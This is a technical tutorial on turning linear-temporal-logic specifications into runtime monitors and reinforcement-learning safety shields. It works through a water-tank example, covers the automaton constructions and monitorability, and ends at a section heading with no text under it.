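# Compiling temporal-logic specifications into runtime monitors and safety shields

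## Temporal rules, monitors, shields and constraints

A temporal-logic specification is a formal statement of what a system may do over time. For example, it can state that a tank never overflows, or that a valve, once opened, stays open for three seconds. Engineers write such rules in logic rather than English so that a program can translate them into executable form. One translation produces a *monitor*, an automaton that reads the system's behavior step by step and reports violations. If the engineer also supplies a model of how the environment can respond, the same rule can be translated into a *shield*, which restricts or replaces an agent's actions to prevent violations. Control engineers often write the rule instead as *constraints*, which are equations and inequalities that an optimizer's plan must satisfy.

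### The water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the existing idea of a shield to learning agents, and one of its examples illustrates all of these constructions. A hot-water tank holds at most 100 liters. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second while the inflow valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 liters flow out per second, an amount the controller cannot control. So the level never falls while the valve is open (it rises by 0 to 2 liters per second) and never rises while the valve is closed.

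Each second, the controller decides only whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the filling level in an unknown way. The aim is a controller that uses little energy. The example suits a learning agent with a shield because the shield can enforce the safety rules, which are known exactly, while the agent learns how to save energy.

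### Traces, labels and the operators of LTL

A *trace* is the sequence of observations and actions that a system produces, one entry per time step. Suppose the tank's trace begins like this:

| Step | Level (liters) | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | closed |
| 1 | 20 | closed |
| 2 | 19.5 | open |
| 3 | 21 | open |

A specification does not use the raw numbers. It uses *labels*, which are true-or-false facts about one step, such as "level below 100" or "valve open" (written *open* and *close* below). Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, combines labels with the usual Boolean connectives: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if ... then". It then adds operators over time:

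- **X** (next step). X *close* is true at step 0, because the valve is closed at step 1.
- **G** (always). G(*level* < 100) is true at step 0 if the level is below 100 at that step and at every later one. Four entries cannot settle this.
- **F** (eventually). F *open* is true at step 0, because the valve is open at step 2.
- **U** (until). *close* U (*level* < 20) is true at step 0: the level drops below 20 at step 2, and the valve is closed at every step before that.

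Only X and U are necessary, because F and G can be defined from U. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define F φ as *true* U φ, and G φ as ¬F ¬φ, "it never happens that φ fails". They define φ₁ U φ₂ to hold at position *i* if and only if φ₂ holds at some position *k* ≥ *i* and φ₁ holds at every position from *i* up to but not including *k*. So φ₂ must hold at some point, and if it holds at *i*, φ₁ need not hold at all.

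A formula is evaluated at the first step of the trace unless an operator moves the point of evaluation. For example, the formula *open* requires the valve to be open at step 0 but does not constrain later steps. Rules meant to hold at every step therefore nearly always start with G.

### The tank's formula

Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's rules as four parts joined by "and":

```
  G(level > 0)
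∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The formula means that at every step, the level is above 0 and below 100. Also at every step, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that, and if it is closed now and open at the next step, it stays open for the two steps after that. The "three seconds" in the English rule are the steps X, XX and XXX, so the second in which the switch takes effect counts as the first of the three.

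The valve settings *closed, open, open, closed* break the last part, regardless of the level. The valve is closed at step 0 and open at step 1, so it must also be open at steps 2 and 3, but it is closed at step 3.

The choice of labels also affects what counts as a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues build an automaton from this formula using three labels for the tank level: below 1 liter, from 1 to 99, and above 99. The automaton accepts only the middle one, so a tank holding half a liter counts as a violation even though it satisfies the formula as written. Here the automaton is stricter than the formula, which hardly matters, but coarser labels that erred in the other direction would let real violations through.

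### Safety and liveness

Once the trace reads *closed, open, open, closed*, the valve rule is broken and nothing that happens later can repair it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, base their definition of a *safety property* on this kind of irreparable violation. A property is the set of permitted infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has some finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a permitted trace. Informally, a safety property rules out a "bad thing", and if the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable step. Classic examples of bad things are two processes being in the same critical section at the same time and a later request being served before an earlier one.

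A *liveness property*, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property. F *open* is an example. A valve that has stayed closed for a million steps could still open at the next one, so no finite observation can refute the rule. Alpern and Schneider's examples include program termination and a guarantee that every request eventually gets service.

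Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, *close* U (*level* < 20) requires that the valve not open before the level drops below 20 (safety) and that the level eventually drop below 20 (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, which consists of the traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in P. Let L consist of all traces that are in P or outside S. The intersection of S and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because any finite prefix either can be extended to a trace in P or cannot, in which case every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

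Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), gives the example that "the drone reaches its target" is liveness, but "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is safety. If the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes, the violation is observable. Similarly, F *open* becomes a safety property if the valve has to open within the first ten steps. In practice, this makes the restriction to safety much less limiting, since an operator who wants something to happen usually wants it by a particular time.

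All four parts of the tank's formula are safety properties, and so is their conjunction. One entry of the trace is enough to check whether the level is between 0 and 100, but checking the valve rule requires memory, because whether the valve may switch now depends on when it last switched.

### Automata, decision processes and learning

A *finite automaton* provides that memory. It has a finite number of states, including a starting state, and a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next entry of the trace. A *safety automaton* also marks some states as safe, and a trace satisfies the specification if the automaton stays in safe states while reading it. For the tank, the state has to record the current valve setting and whether the valve has held it for one, two, or at least three seconds, which makes six safe states plus an error state.

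While the automaton describes the rule, a *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes the world in which an agent acts. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and chosen action, and a reward for each transition. In the tank example, the state would include the water level, and the actions would be opening and closing the valve. The next level is uncertain because the flows vary, and a lower energy bill could mean a higher reward.

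In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an MDP without being given its probabilities and rewards in advance. At each step it observes the state, picks an action, and receives a reward. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected return. The return is the weighted sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

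Trial and error creates the safety problem, because an agent may discover that an overflow is bad by causing one. Penalizing unsafe actions in the reward helps, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee safety, even after the agent stops exploring and takes the actions it rates highest.

### Three uses of one formula

| | Needs | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | the formula | a verdict at each step: violated, satisfied or undecided |
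| Shield | the formula and an environment model | the allowed actions, or a safe replacement for an unsafe one |
| Optimizer constraints | the formula, a model and a planning horizon | a plan |

Suppose that the tank holds 98 liters, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent now wants to open it.

A monitor returns "undecided" for the new entry. The level is below 100 and the valve was free to switch, so there is no violation yet, and the monitor cannot predict one because the formula does not describe how water flows. It will return "violated" once the level reaches the limit. Bauer and colleagues stress that this kind of checking only detects violations and does not affect what the program does, although other systems can react to the verdict, for instance by running repair code. Because a monitor follows a single execution as it happens, it can check a black box without a model.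 Model checking, the older technique that examines every possible execution before the system runs, needs a precise model of the whole system.

A shield refuses the action because its environment model includes an inflow of up to 2 liters per second and the possibility of no outflow. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, so opening it could add 6 liters and bring the total to 104, which is over the limit. A shield can act before the agent by giving it a list of safe actions (a *preemptive* shield), or after it by checking the chosen action and replacing it if necessary (a *post-posed* shield). Both kinds are meant to interfere as little as possible and leave every safe choice to the agent. Könighofer and colleagues state plainly that the guarantee is always relative to the model. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

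An optimizer would choose the valve settings itself, without considering the agent's proposed action. It takes the current level, a model of the flows and a horizon of, say, ten seconds, and searches for ten valve settings that minimize an objective function, with the rules as constraints on the ten planned steps. In *receding-horizon control*, the system applies the first setting, measures the level again and makes a new plan. The optimizer needs an objective function it can compute to rank the permitted plans, and the tank example does not have one.

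### The question

It is not obvious that a compiled monitor or shield offers anything that the constraints do not. All three start from the same formula, a shield depends on a model just as an optimizer does, and a controller that plans only safe actions seems to have little use for a shield that blocks unsafe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues favor shields mainly because they clearly separate safety from performance, so the safety guarantee does not depend on the inner workings of the learning algorithm. They also argue that methods that compute a whole controller from a specification, including a receding-horizon approach by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues that they discuss, need a faithful and precise model of the physical system. Such a model is hard to get and requires a lot of computation to use, whereas a shield needs only a coarse model of whatever affects safety.

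These are two different claims, and one could be true without the other. An engineer could also run an optimizer as a separate safety check on someone else's controller, which would give it much of the same independence without an automaton. The argument for monitors is different. Constraints inside an optimizer apply to the plan, whereas a monitor checks what the tank actually did. It can therefore catch a violation that occurs because the valve sticks or the inflow is stronger than the model allows, even if the plan was flawless.

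## From a formula to a monitor

An LTL formula describes infinite traces, but a monitor only ever sees a finite one. Bauer and colleagues bridge this gap by considering every way in which the trace could continue. After a finite trace *u*, the verdict on a formula φ is

- *satisfied* if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- *violated* if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- *undecided* otherwise.

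The rule *close* U *low*, with *low* short for "level below 20", can produce all three verdicts. If the valve stays closed until the level drops below 20, the rule is satisfied whatever happens later. If the valve opens before then, the rule is violated. Until either happens, the verdict is "undecided". Bauer and colleagues consider this third value necessary because a monitor with only "true" and "false" would have to report success or failure during this period, and both would be misleading.

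No program can try infinitely many continuations while the tank is running, so the construction settles the question in advance, using automata that read infinite traces.

### Büchi automata

An ordinary finite automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends, but an infinite trace has no end. A *Büchi automaton* accepts an infinite trace if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading the trace. For the rule "the valve is open infinitely often", two states are enough. The automaton enters the accepting state whenever the valve is open and the non-accepting state whenever it is closed. If the valve eventually closes for good, the automaton visits the accepting state only finitely often and rejects the trace.

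A Büchi automaton may be *nondeterministic*, meaning that the same entry can allow several next states. Each sequence of choices is a *run*, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one run on it is accepting. Some nondeterministic Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent.

A classic algorithm by Vardi and Wolper turns any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. As Könighofer explains in *Model Checking for LTL*, a set of lecture slides, each state of the automaton is a set of subformulas that must hold from that point of the trace onward. The transitions pass obligations along:

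- If X φ is in the current state, φ must be in the next one.
- If φ₁ U φ₂ is in the current state, then either φ₂ holds now, or φ₁ holds now and φ₁ U φ₂ is also in the next state.

A run could postpone φ₂ forever by always taking the second option for U. The acceptance condition prevents this by requiring that, for every U formula, the run infinitely often visits a state in which φ₂ holds or the U formula is not an obligation. If there are several U formulas, a final step combines their conditions into one by making a copy of the automaton for each condition.

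Because the states are sets of subformulas, their number grows exponentially with the length of the formula. For a formula with the same shape as *close* U *low*, Könighofer's version has eight states plus a starting state. Bauer and colleagues use a translation that needs only two states.

### From two Büchi automata to one monitor

The construction has seven steps, shown here for φ = *close* U *low*.

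1. Translate both φ and ¬φ into Büchi automata. The automaton for φ starts in a state *wait*. It can stay there as long as the valve is closed, and it can move to *done* when the level is low. *Done* is accepting and loops on every entry. The automaton for ¬φ starts in *watch*, can stay there as long as the level is not low, and can move to *broken* if the valve is open while the level is not low. *Broken* also loops on every entry. Both of its states are accepting, since a trace on which the level never gets low violates φ too.

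2. In each automaton, mark the *live* states, from which an accepting run still exists. These are the states that can reach a cycle through an accepting state, and standard graph algorithms find them in linear time. All four states in the example are live. The step matters more for a contradictory rule such as G *close* ∧ F *open*. Its automaton can keep reading "closed" forever while postponing "open", but no such run is accepting. The marking shows that even the starting state is dead, so the monitor reports a violation before the first entry.

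3. Read the results as automata on finite traces. Ignore the Büchi condition, and let each automaton accept a finite trace if it can be in a live state at the end. The automaton for φ now accepts exactly the finite traces that can still be extended to satisfy φ, and the automaton for ¬φ exactly those that can still be extended to violate it.

4. Make both automata deterministic with the *subset construction*, which keeps track of all the states that the original automaton could be in. If the first entry is "closed, low", the automaton for φ could be in *wait* or in *done*, so the new state is the set {*wait*, *done*}. If the first entry is "open, not low", it has no possible move, and the new state is the empty set.

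5. Take the *product*, a single automaton whose states are pairs, one state from each of the two automata. It runs both side by side.

6. Attach a verdict to each pair. If the automaton for ¬φ has no live state left, no continuation can violate φ, and the verdict is "satisfied". If the automaton for φ has none left, the verdict is "violated". If both have one, it is "undecided". They cannot both run out, because every infinite trace satisfies either φ or ¬φ.

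7. Minimize the result by merging states that no continuation can tell apart. The example has five reachable pairs, which merge into three states, one for each verdict.

Bauer and colleagues apply the construction to a real C++ problem with the same structure, in which no thread may start before initialization has finished, and their monitor also has three states. Their software, LTL3 Tools, takes a formula on the command line and draws the monitor, with violated states in red, satisfied states in green and undecided states in yellow.

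The monitor gives its verdict as early as the formula allows. Once no continuation of a trace can satisfy the formula, adding entries cannot change that, so the verdict is defined as "violated" from the first entry where this happens. Bauer and colleagues prove that their monitor gives the defined verdict after every finite trace. A monitor that reported the violation one entry earlier would sometimes be wrong, because some continuation could still satisfy the formula at that point.

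The machine is also the smallest deterministic monitor for the property. If the same continuation can lead to different verdicts after two finite traces, a deterministic monitor must be in different states after those traces, because from the same state it would give the same verdict. Minimization merges all states that no continuation distinguishes in this way.

### The valve rule by hand

The valve rule, which consists of the last two parts of the tank's formula (V for short), is simple enough to do without the algorithm. The monitor has to remember the current setting and for how many more steps the valve must keep it, which is two right after a switch. Let O2, O1 and O0 be the states in which the valve is open and must stay open for two, one or zero more steps, and let C2, C1 and C0 be the same for a closed valve. These six live states, an error state and a starting state make up the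 whole monitor:

| State | Next state if open | Next state if closed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | O0 | C0 |
| O2 | O1 | Error |
| O1 | O0 | Error |
| O0 | O0 | C2 |
| C2 | Error | C1 |
| C1 | Error | C0 |
| C0 | O2 | C0 |
| Error | Error | Error |

The monitor needs the starting state because the formula, taken literally, doesn't restrict the first action. A switch consists of two consecutive entries with different settings, so the first entry can't be a switch, and the valve may change at the next step. The trace *open, closed, closed, closed* therefore satisfies V. If the monitor started in C0, the same trace would lead to an error at its second entry, because the first "open" would count as a switch.

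The automaton that Alshiekh and colleagues published appears to start in C0, as if the valve had been closed for a long time. This fits the 602 states in the product of the automaton and their tank model, which are six valve states times 100 water levels, plus two merged end states. Starting in C0 is reasonable for a real tank but slightly stricter than the formula.

Here is how the monitor reads one trace that keeps the rule and one that breaks it:

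| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, good trace | closed | open | open | open | closed |
| State | C0 | O2 | O1 | O0 | C2 |
| Valve, bad trace | closed | open | open | closed | |
| State | C0 | O2 | O1 | Error | |

The monitor reports "undecided" at every step of the good trace, and would do so forever. From each of the six live states, a badly timed switch can still lead to the error state, so the monitor never reports "satisfied". On the bad trace, it reports "violated" at step 3. It could not have done so at step 2 because the valve might still have stayed open.

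The trace *closed, open, closed* shows what "as early as possible" means. The monitor reports the violation at the third entry because no fourth entry could repair it. A simple checker might wait for the fourth entry before evaluating the formula, since the formula covers four consecutive entries.

### Spot's shorter construction

Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, builds monitors from the formula alone, without its negation. Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor* lists five steps: translate the formula into a generalized Büchi automaton, remove the parts that cannot reach an accepting cycle, drop the acceptance condition, determinize, and minimize. The resulting automaton has no error state and reports a violation when it has no transition for the next entry. For the valve rule, this yields the table above without the "Error" row.

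The method goes back to d'Amorim and Roşu. Their main theorem, which Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi restate in *Optimized Temporal Monitors for SystemC*, is that the automaton first rejects a trace at exactly the entry that makes it irreparable. The automaton therefore detects violations as early as the three-valued monitor does, but it has no "satisfied" verdict. On *close* U *low*, it keeps running after the level has dropped, and an observer cannot tell whether the rule has been fulfilled or is still pending. This makes no difference for the valve rule, which never produces a "satisfied" verdict.

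If the formula isn't a safety property, Spot's monitor checks the smallest safety property that contains it. Spot's example is the rule that after a button press, a red light stays on until a green one comes on. The monitor detects when the red light goes out too soon, but not when it stays on forever.

Spot can also leave the monitor nondeterministic and shrink it by other means. Unless the user asks for a deterministic monitor, Spot builds both versions and keeps the smaller one.

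### Rewriting the formula

Another approach needs no automaton at all. After each entry, the monitor replaces the formula with what remains to be satisfied from the next entry on. It replaces every label with *true* or *false* and applies these rules to the operators:

```
X φ       becomes   φ
G φ       becomes   (φ, rewritten) ∧ G φ
φ₁ U φ₂   becomes   (φ₂, rewritten) ∨ ((φ₁, rewritten) ∧ (φ₁ U φ₂))
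```

If the formula simplifies to *true*, the specification is satisfied, and if it simplifies to *false*, the specification is violated. The rules pass on the same obligations as the transitions of the Büchi automaton, but the monitor keeps all the alternatives in one formula instead of choosing between them.

On the bad trace, the monitor starts with V. After "closed", the remaining formula is V ∧ (*open* → (X *open* ∧ XX *open*)), so if the valve opens now, it must stay open for two more steps. After "open", this becomes V ∧ *open* ∧ X *open*, and after another "open" it becomes V ∧ *open*. The final "closed" makes *open* false, which makes the whole formula false. The formulas left after these four steps correspond one to one to the states C0, O2, O1 and Error. In effect, the rewriting monitor builds the automaton as it runs, but only the part that the trace visits.

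A rewriting monitor can report a violation late if its simplification rules miss a contradiction. Suppose one engineer requires the valve to open eventually after an alarm, and another requires it to stay closed forever. After an alarm, the remaining formula is F *open* ∧ G *close*. A simple rewriting monitor keeps this formula and reports "undecided" at every step while the valve is closed. The three-valued monitor reports the violation at the alarm, because marking the live states has already exposed the contradiction.

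Bauer and colleagues discuss the same problem in terms of Kupferman and Vardi's *informative prefixes*, which are finite traces that show step by step why a formula fails. Some monitoring algorithms recognize only informative prefixes, so their verdicts depend on how the engineer wrote the formula. For example, G(*p* ∨ F *false*) means the same as G *p*, but none of its violations is informative. A rewriting monitor could avoid this by testing every remaining formula for satisfiability. That problem is PSPACE-complete, however, and Bauer and colleagues reject a closely related test on automata because it requires too much computation at run time. Their construction does this computation once, before the system starts.

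### Formulas about the past

Much of the difficulty comes from operators that refer to the future, which the monitor hasn't seen yet. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu avoided it in 2002 with a method for formulas about the past. These use operators such as Y ("at the previous step") and S ("since"), where φ₁ S φ₂ means that φ₂ held at some point and φ₁ has held at every step after that. The value of such a formula depends only on the current entry and on values from one step earlier:

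```
Y φ now       =   φ one step ago
φ₁ S φ₂ now   =   φ₂ now ∨ (φ₁ now ∧ (φ₁ S φ₂ one step ago))
```

At each step, the monitor evaluates the subformulas from the smallest up to the whole formula and stores the values required at the next step. The work per step is proportional to the length of the formula, and the memory is about one bit per subformula.

The valve rule is easy to turn around. Instead of saying what must follow a switch, it can say what a recent switch requires now:

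```
just_opened = open ∧ Y close
just_closed = close ∧ Y open

  G((Y just_opened ∨ YY just_opened) → open)
∧ G((Y just_closed ∨ YY just_closed) → close)
```

On the bad trace, *just_opened* is true at step 1, so YY *just_opened* is true at step 3. The valve is closed at that step, so the monitor reports a violation at the same entry as the automaton. A single bit, the value of Y *close* at step 0, determines the starting state. If it is false, the first action is unconstrained, as in the literal formula. If it is true, the monitor behaves as if the valve had long been closed.

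It is not quite fair to compare this method directly with the automaton, although it appears to need far fewer resources. According to Bauer and colleagues, approaches with better complexity than theirs either exclude some properties, use a variant of LTL in which some properties need longer formulas, or replace the single deterministic automaton with something that does more work at run time. An engineer who can state a rule naturally in terms of the past, as with the valve, gets the savings without extra work. If the rule exists only as a complicated formula about the future, someone has to convert it first, and the result may be much longer.

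### How large monitors get

Translating a formula of length *n* into a Büchi automaton can produce exponentially many states, and the subset construction can add another exponential, so the monitor can have on the order of 2^(2^*n*) states. Minimization doesn't always prevent this growth, because Kupferman and Vardi proved that for some formulas every deterministic monitor is doubly exponential in size. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) gives the same sizes for LTL. It also applies the construction to a temporal logic for concurrent programs, where the Büchi automaton alone can grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials.

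Finkbeiner and Kuhtz's *Monitor Circuits for LTL with Bounded and Unbounded Future* gives an example of a harmless-looking rule that leads to an enormous monitor: the system must report a cache hit if the current input has occurred in the last 100 steps. A deterministic automaton needs a different state for every combination of inputs it may have to remember. With 8-bit inputs, there are 256 possible inputs and more than 10^70 ways to choose which 100 of them occurred recently.

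The same rule is easy to check if the monitor instead stores the last 100 inputs, which takes 800 bits, and compares each new input with them. Finkbeiner and Kuhtz generalize this idea using the *horizon* of a formula, which they define as the number of future steps on which its value can depend. If φ has a finite horizon, a monitor can check G φ with a buffer of recent entries and a fixed logic circuit whose size is polynomial in that of the formula. The horizon of the valve rule is three, so its buffer holds four valve settings.

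For formulas that mix bounded and unbounded parts, the size of their circuit is at worst exponential in the size of what remains after removing the bounded parts, which they report is usually small in practice. They wanted to make it unnecessary to follow a recommendation in the hardware specification standard PSL that engineers use only a "simple subset" of the language for runtime monitoring. This subset limits the use of "or".

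Measurements on real specifications are much more encouraging than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues used a collection of 447 temporal-logic specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had compiled in a survey of practical use. The collection labels 108 of them as LTL, and 97 of these were syntactically correct. For 43, the monitor consisted of a single "undecided" state, since no finite trace can settle them. In the other 54 cases,

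- the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula,
- the monitor always had fewer states than the two Büchi automata together, sometimes far fewer,
- states and transitions together nearly always came to less than 100.

So the double exponential did not appear in any of these formulas. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the small sizes come from the formulas in the collection, not from their method. Dwyer's patterns are mostly short rules about the order of a few events, such as "P must always precede Q". The valve rule is similar, with eight states. Rules that compare current data with past data, like the cache rule, are different, so we can learn little about them from the measurements.

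### The cost of each step

Running the deterministic monitor takes very little computation. At each step, the program evaluates the labels, looks up the next state in a table and reads the verdict. The time per step does not depend on how long the system has been running. If the verdict is "satisfied" or "violated", monitoring can stop, because the verdict will never change.

The table has one row per state and one column per combination of labels. The valve rule's table has 16 entries. Each additional label doubles the number of columns, so a rule with ten independent labels needs 1,024 columns. A monitor can instead store conditions such as "open and not low" on its transitions and evaluate them at each step.

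If the deterministic automaton is too large to build, the monitor can carry out the subset construction while it runs. It stores the two nondeterministic automata and tracks the set of states each could be in. This avoids the second exponential blowup, but the monitor must update a whole set of states at each step. Bauer and colleagues implemented this variant too and conclude that it typically saves memory, but only if the nondeterministic automata are minimized first.

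Tabakov and colleagues argue that a monitor's run time matters more than its size or the time needed to generate it, since engineers compile a monitor once and run it many times. They work with SystemC, a C++ library for simulating hardware designs. In earlier SystemC experiments, Tabakov and Vardi had measured a slowdown of 0.05% to 1% per hand-written monitor. That is negligible for one rule, but a large hardware model can come with thousands. If the slowdowns add up, 1,000 monitors would make a simulation take 50% longer at the low end of that range and eleven times as long at the high end.

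Tabakov and colleagues compared 33 ways of turning an automaton into code on more than 1,300 formulas to learn how to keep automatically generated monitors fast. The variants differed in whether they determinized the automaton before or during the run, how they represented combinations of labels, whether they left out combinations that cannot occur, and how they encoded transitions. These choices make no noticeable difference for the water tank because its monitor processes only one entry per second.

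## What a monitor can decide, and how it handles deadlines and measurements

For some formulas, the construction in the previous section produces a monitor that can only report "undecided". One of them is G F *open*, "the valve is open infinitely often". After any finite trace, the valve could stay closed forever, which would violate the formula, or open once a minute forever, which would satisfy it. Minimization therefore shrinks the monitor to a single state. A more practical example is G(*request* → F *grant*), "every request eventually gets a grant". No finite trace can violate this formula, because an overdue grant can still arrive, and none can guarantee it, because a later request can go unanswered.

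### Monitorability

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace *ugly* if no finite continuation of it leads to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly traces, meaning that a verdict always remains possible. The 43 formulas from Dwyer's collection with one-state monitors are not monitorable, because even the empty trace is ugly for them. The other 54 formulas are monitorable.

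A monitor can also lose any chance of reaching a verdict partway through a trace. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, give an example that, adapted to the tank, is *open* → G F *open*. If the valve is closed at step 0, the formula is satisfied at once. If it is open, G F *open* remains, which no finite trace can decide, so the operator may as well switch the monitor off. Grosen and colleagues call such a formula *weakly* monitorable because at least one finite trace yields a verdict.

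All safety properties are monitorable. If a finite trace is still undecided, some continuation violates the property, and by the definition of safety this violation shows after finitely many steps. The same argument with "satisfies" in place of "violates" covers the negations of safety properties, called *guarantee* or *co-safety* properties, such as F *open*. It is a popular belief that monitoring works only for safety properties, and Bauer and colleagues refute it with a formula that belongs to neither class:

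```
((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p
```

If *p* holds forever, the formula is true, but no finite prefix of the trace confirms this, because *p*, *q* and *r* could all fail at the next step. If only *q* holds forever, the formula is false, but no finite prefix refutes it, because *r* could still occur. One more step can still settle any undecided trace, because a step with *r* makes the formula true and a step with none of the three makes it false.

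This example joins a guarantee property and a safety property with "or". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) places it in a larger class by proving that "and", "or" and negation all preserve monitorability. For "and", the trace can be extended until the first formula has a verdict. If that verdict is "violated", the conjunction is violated too. If it is "satisfied", the trace can be extended further until the second formula has a verdict, which is also the verdict on the conjunction.

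They also show that any property becomes monitorable if one adds "or event *c* occurs at some point", so the definition guarantees little. Suppose the tank has an emergency stop button. The formula F *stop* ∨ G F *open* is monitorable, since pressing the button satisfies it after any trace. But if nobody presses the button, the monitor never reports anything, even if the valve has closed for good.

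*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A formula is *violation monitorable* if some monitor detects every violation without false alarms, and *satisfaction monitorable* if some monitor does the same for every satisfaction. The emergency-stop formula and the formula with *p*, *q* and *r* are neither violation monitorable nor satisfaction monitorable. Spot's documentation uses a still narrower definition, equating monitorable properties with safety properties. An engineer who wants to catch dangerous behavior needs to detect every violation, which is possible only for safety properties.

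### What a deadline adds and costs

Spot's traffic-light rule, G(*press* → *red* U *green*), shows why the choice of definition matters. It is monitorable in Bauer and colleagues' sense, because a button press with both lights off violates it after any trace. Yet one kind of violation always escapes. Spot's monitor for the rule has two states, which we can call *idle* and *waiting*:

| State | Green on | Only red on | Both off |
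|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, button pressed | Idle | Waiting | Violation |
| Idle, button not pressed | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| Waiting | Idle | Waiting | Violation |

The monitor can stay in *waiting* indefinitely, so it checks a weaker rule, G(*press* → *red* W *green*), where W ("weak until") also allows red to stay on forever without green.

A deadline lets the monitor detect a violation. Suppose green must come on at most *k* steps after the press. The monitor then needs *k* waiting states to count down the remaining steps, and it reports a violation if the countdown ends without green. With the idle state, that makes *k* + 1 live states, or 11 for a deadline of ten steps. A second press during the wait adds no states, because its deadline is later and the same green light meets both deadlines.

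The number of states rises steeply if one response cannot satisfy several requests. If green has to come on *exactly* *k* steps after each press, the monitor must record in which of the last *k* steps someone pressed the button. That takes 2^*k* states, which is 1,024 for ten steps and over a million for twenty. A buffer of *k* bits holds the same information, as with Finkbeiner and Kuhtz's cache rule.

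A deadline also changes the rule. If green comes on one step late, it violates the new formula but not the original. A shorter deadline lets the monitor report a real fault sooner but can cause false alarms.

Amara and colleagues give a test that shows when a formula has enough deadlines. It applies to metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to U. Write the formula using only ¬, ∧ and U, and count the negations that apply to each U without a time constraint. If the number is odd for every such U, a monitor can detect every violation. If it is even for every such U, a monitor can detect every satisfaction. The request rule becomes

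```
¬(true U (request ∧ ¬(true U grant)))
```

One negation applies to the first U and two apply to the second, so the test guarantees neither kind of detection. If the grant must come within five seconds, the second U has a time constraint and no longer counts in the test. That leaves only the first U, which has one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation.

### Other ways to judge an unfinished trace

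The verdict "undecided" gives little information. For the traffic-light rule, a three-valued monitor returns it both while a pedestrian is waiting and after every press has led to a green light.

A formula in finite-trace LTL (LTLf) is always either true or false, because LTLf treats the trace as complete. F *open* is false if the valve has not opened by the last entry, and G(*level* < 100) is true if the level was below 100 in every entry. This makes sense for the log of a finished batch job, but on a running system the result can change as the trace grows. If the valve settings are *closed, closed, open*, F *open* is false after two entries and true after three. Amjad and colleagues reject LTLf for monitoring because the system keeps running after the finite observation ends.

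Leucker's slides *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* compare the options using four requirements, two of which concern when a monitor should give a final verdict. *Impartiality* means that a monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation could lead to a different one. *Anticipation* means that it gives a final verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. LTLf is not impartial, whereas the three-valued semantics meets both requirements.

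Anticipation makes evaluation harder. F *open* ∨ F *close* is satisfied before the first entry, because the valve is always either open or closed, but each half is undecided on its own. A program therefore cannot compute the verdict by combining the verdicts on the two halves. Amjad and colleagues show that one can build the meaning of a formula from its parts if each part stands for a set of traces instead of a single verdict.

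A four-valued semantics, RV-LTL, keeps the two final verdicts and splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". The monitor chooses between these by checking whether the formula would be true or false if the trace ended now. On the request rule, where a three-valued monitor never reports anything useful, this shows the operator whether a request is pending. But the verdict is the same whether the request has been pending for a millisecond or a week, so RV-LTL does not replace a deadline.

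Leucker also describes *predictive* monitors, which use a model of the system and consider only the continuations it allows. If the valve can never open after a lockout in the model, the monitor reports F *open* as violated at the lockout. A fourth verdict covers traces that the model rules out, such as one where the water level jumps by five liters in one second.

Robust LTL (rLTL) distinguishes degrees of violation. For the rule G(*level* < 100), its monitor checks four conditions: the level is below 100 (1) at every step, (2) at all but finitely many steps, (3) at infinitely many steps, and (4) at least once. If the tank starts at 98 liters, condition 4 is true and the others are undecided. If the next reading is 101, condition 1 becomes false. Conditions 2 and 3 stay undecided forever, because no finite trace can settle them.

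Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, tested this approach on the same 97 formulas as Bauer and colleagues. All 97 were monitorable, compared with 54 under the three-valued semantics. On those 54, the rLTL monitors had about 1.5 times as many states on average, and none of the 97 had more than eight. The gain is smaller than these counts suggest, because a formula counts as monitorable if the monitor can always still settle at least one of the four answers. For G F *open*, the monitor can only ever report that the valve has been open at least once, and for the negation of G F *open*, it can never settle any of the four answers.

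### Seconds instead of steps

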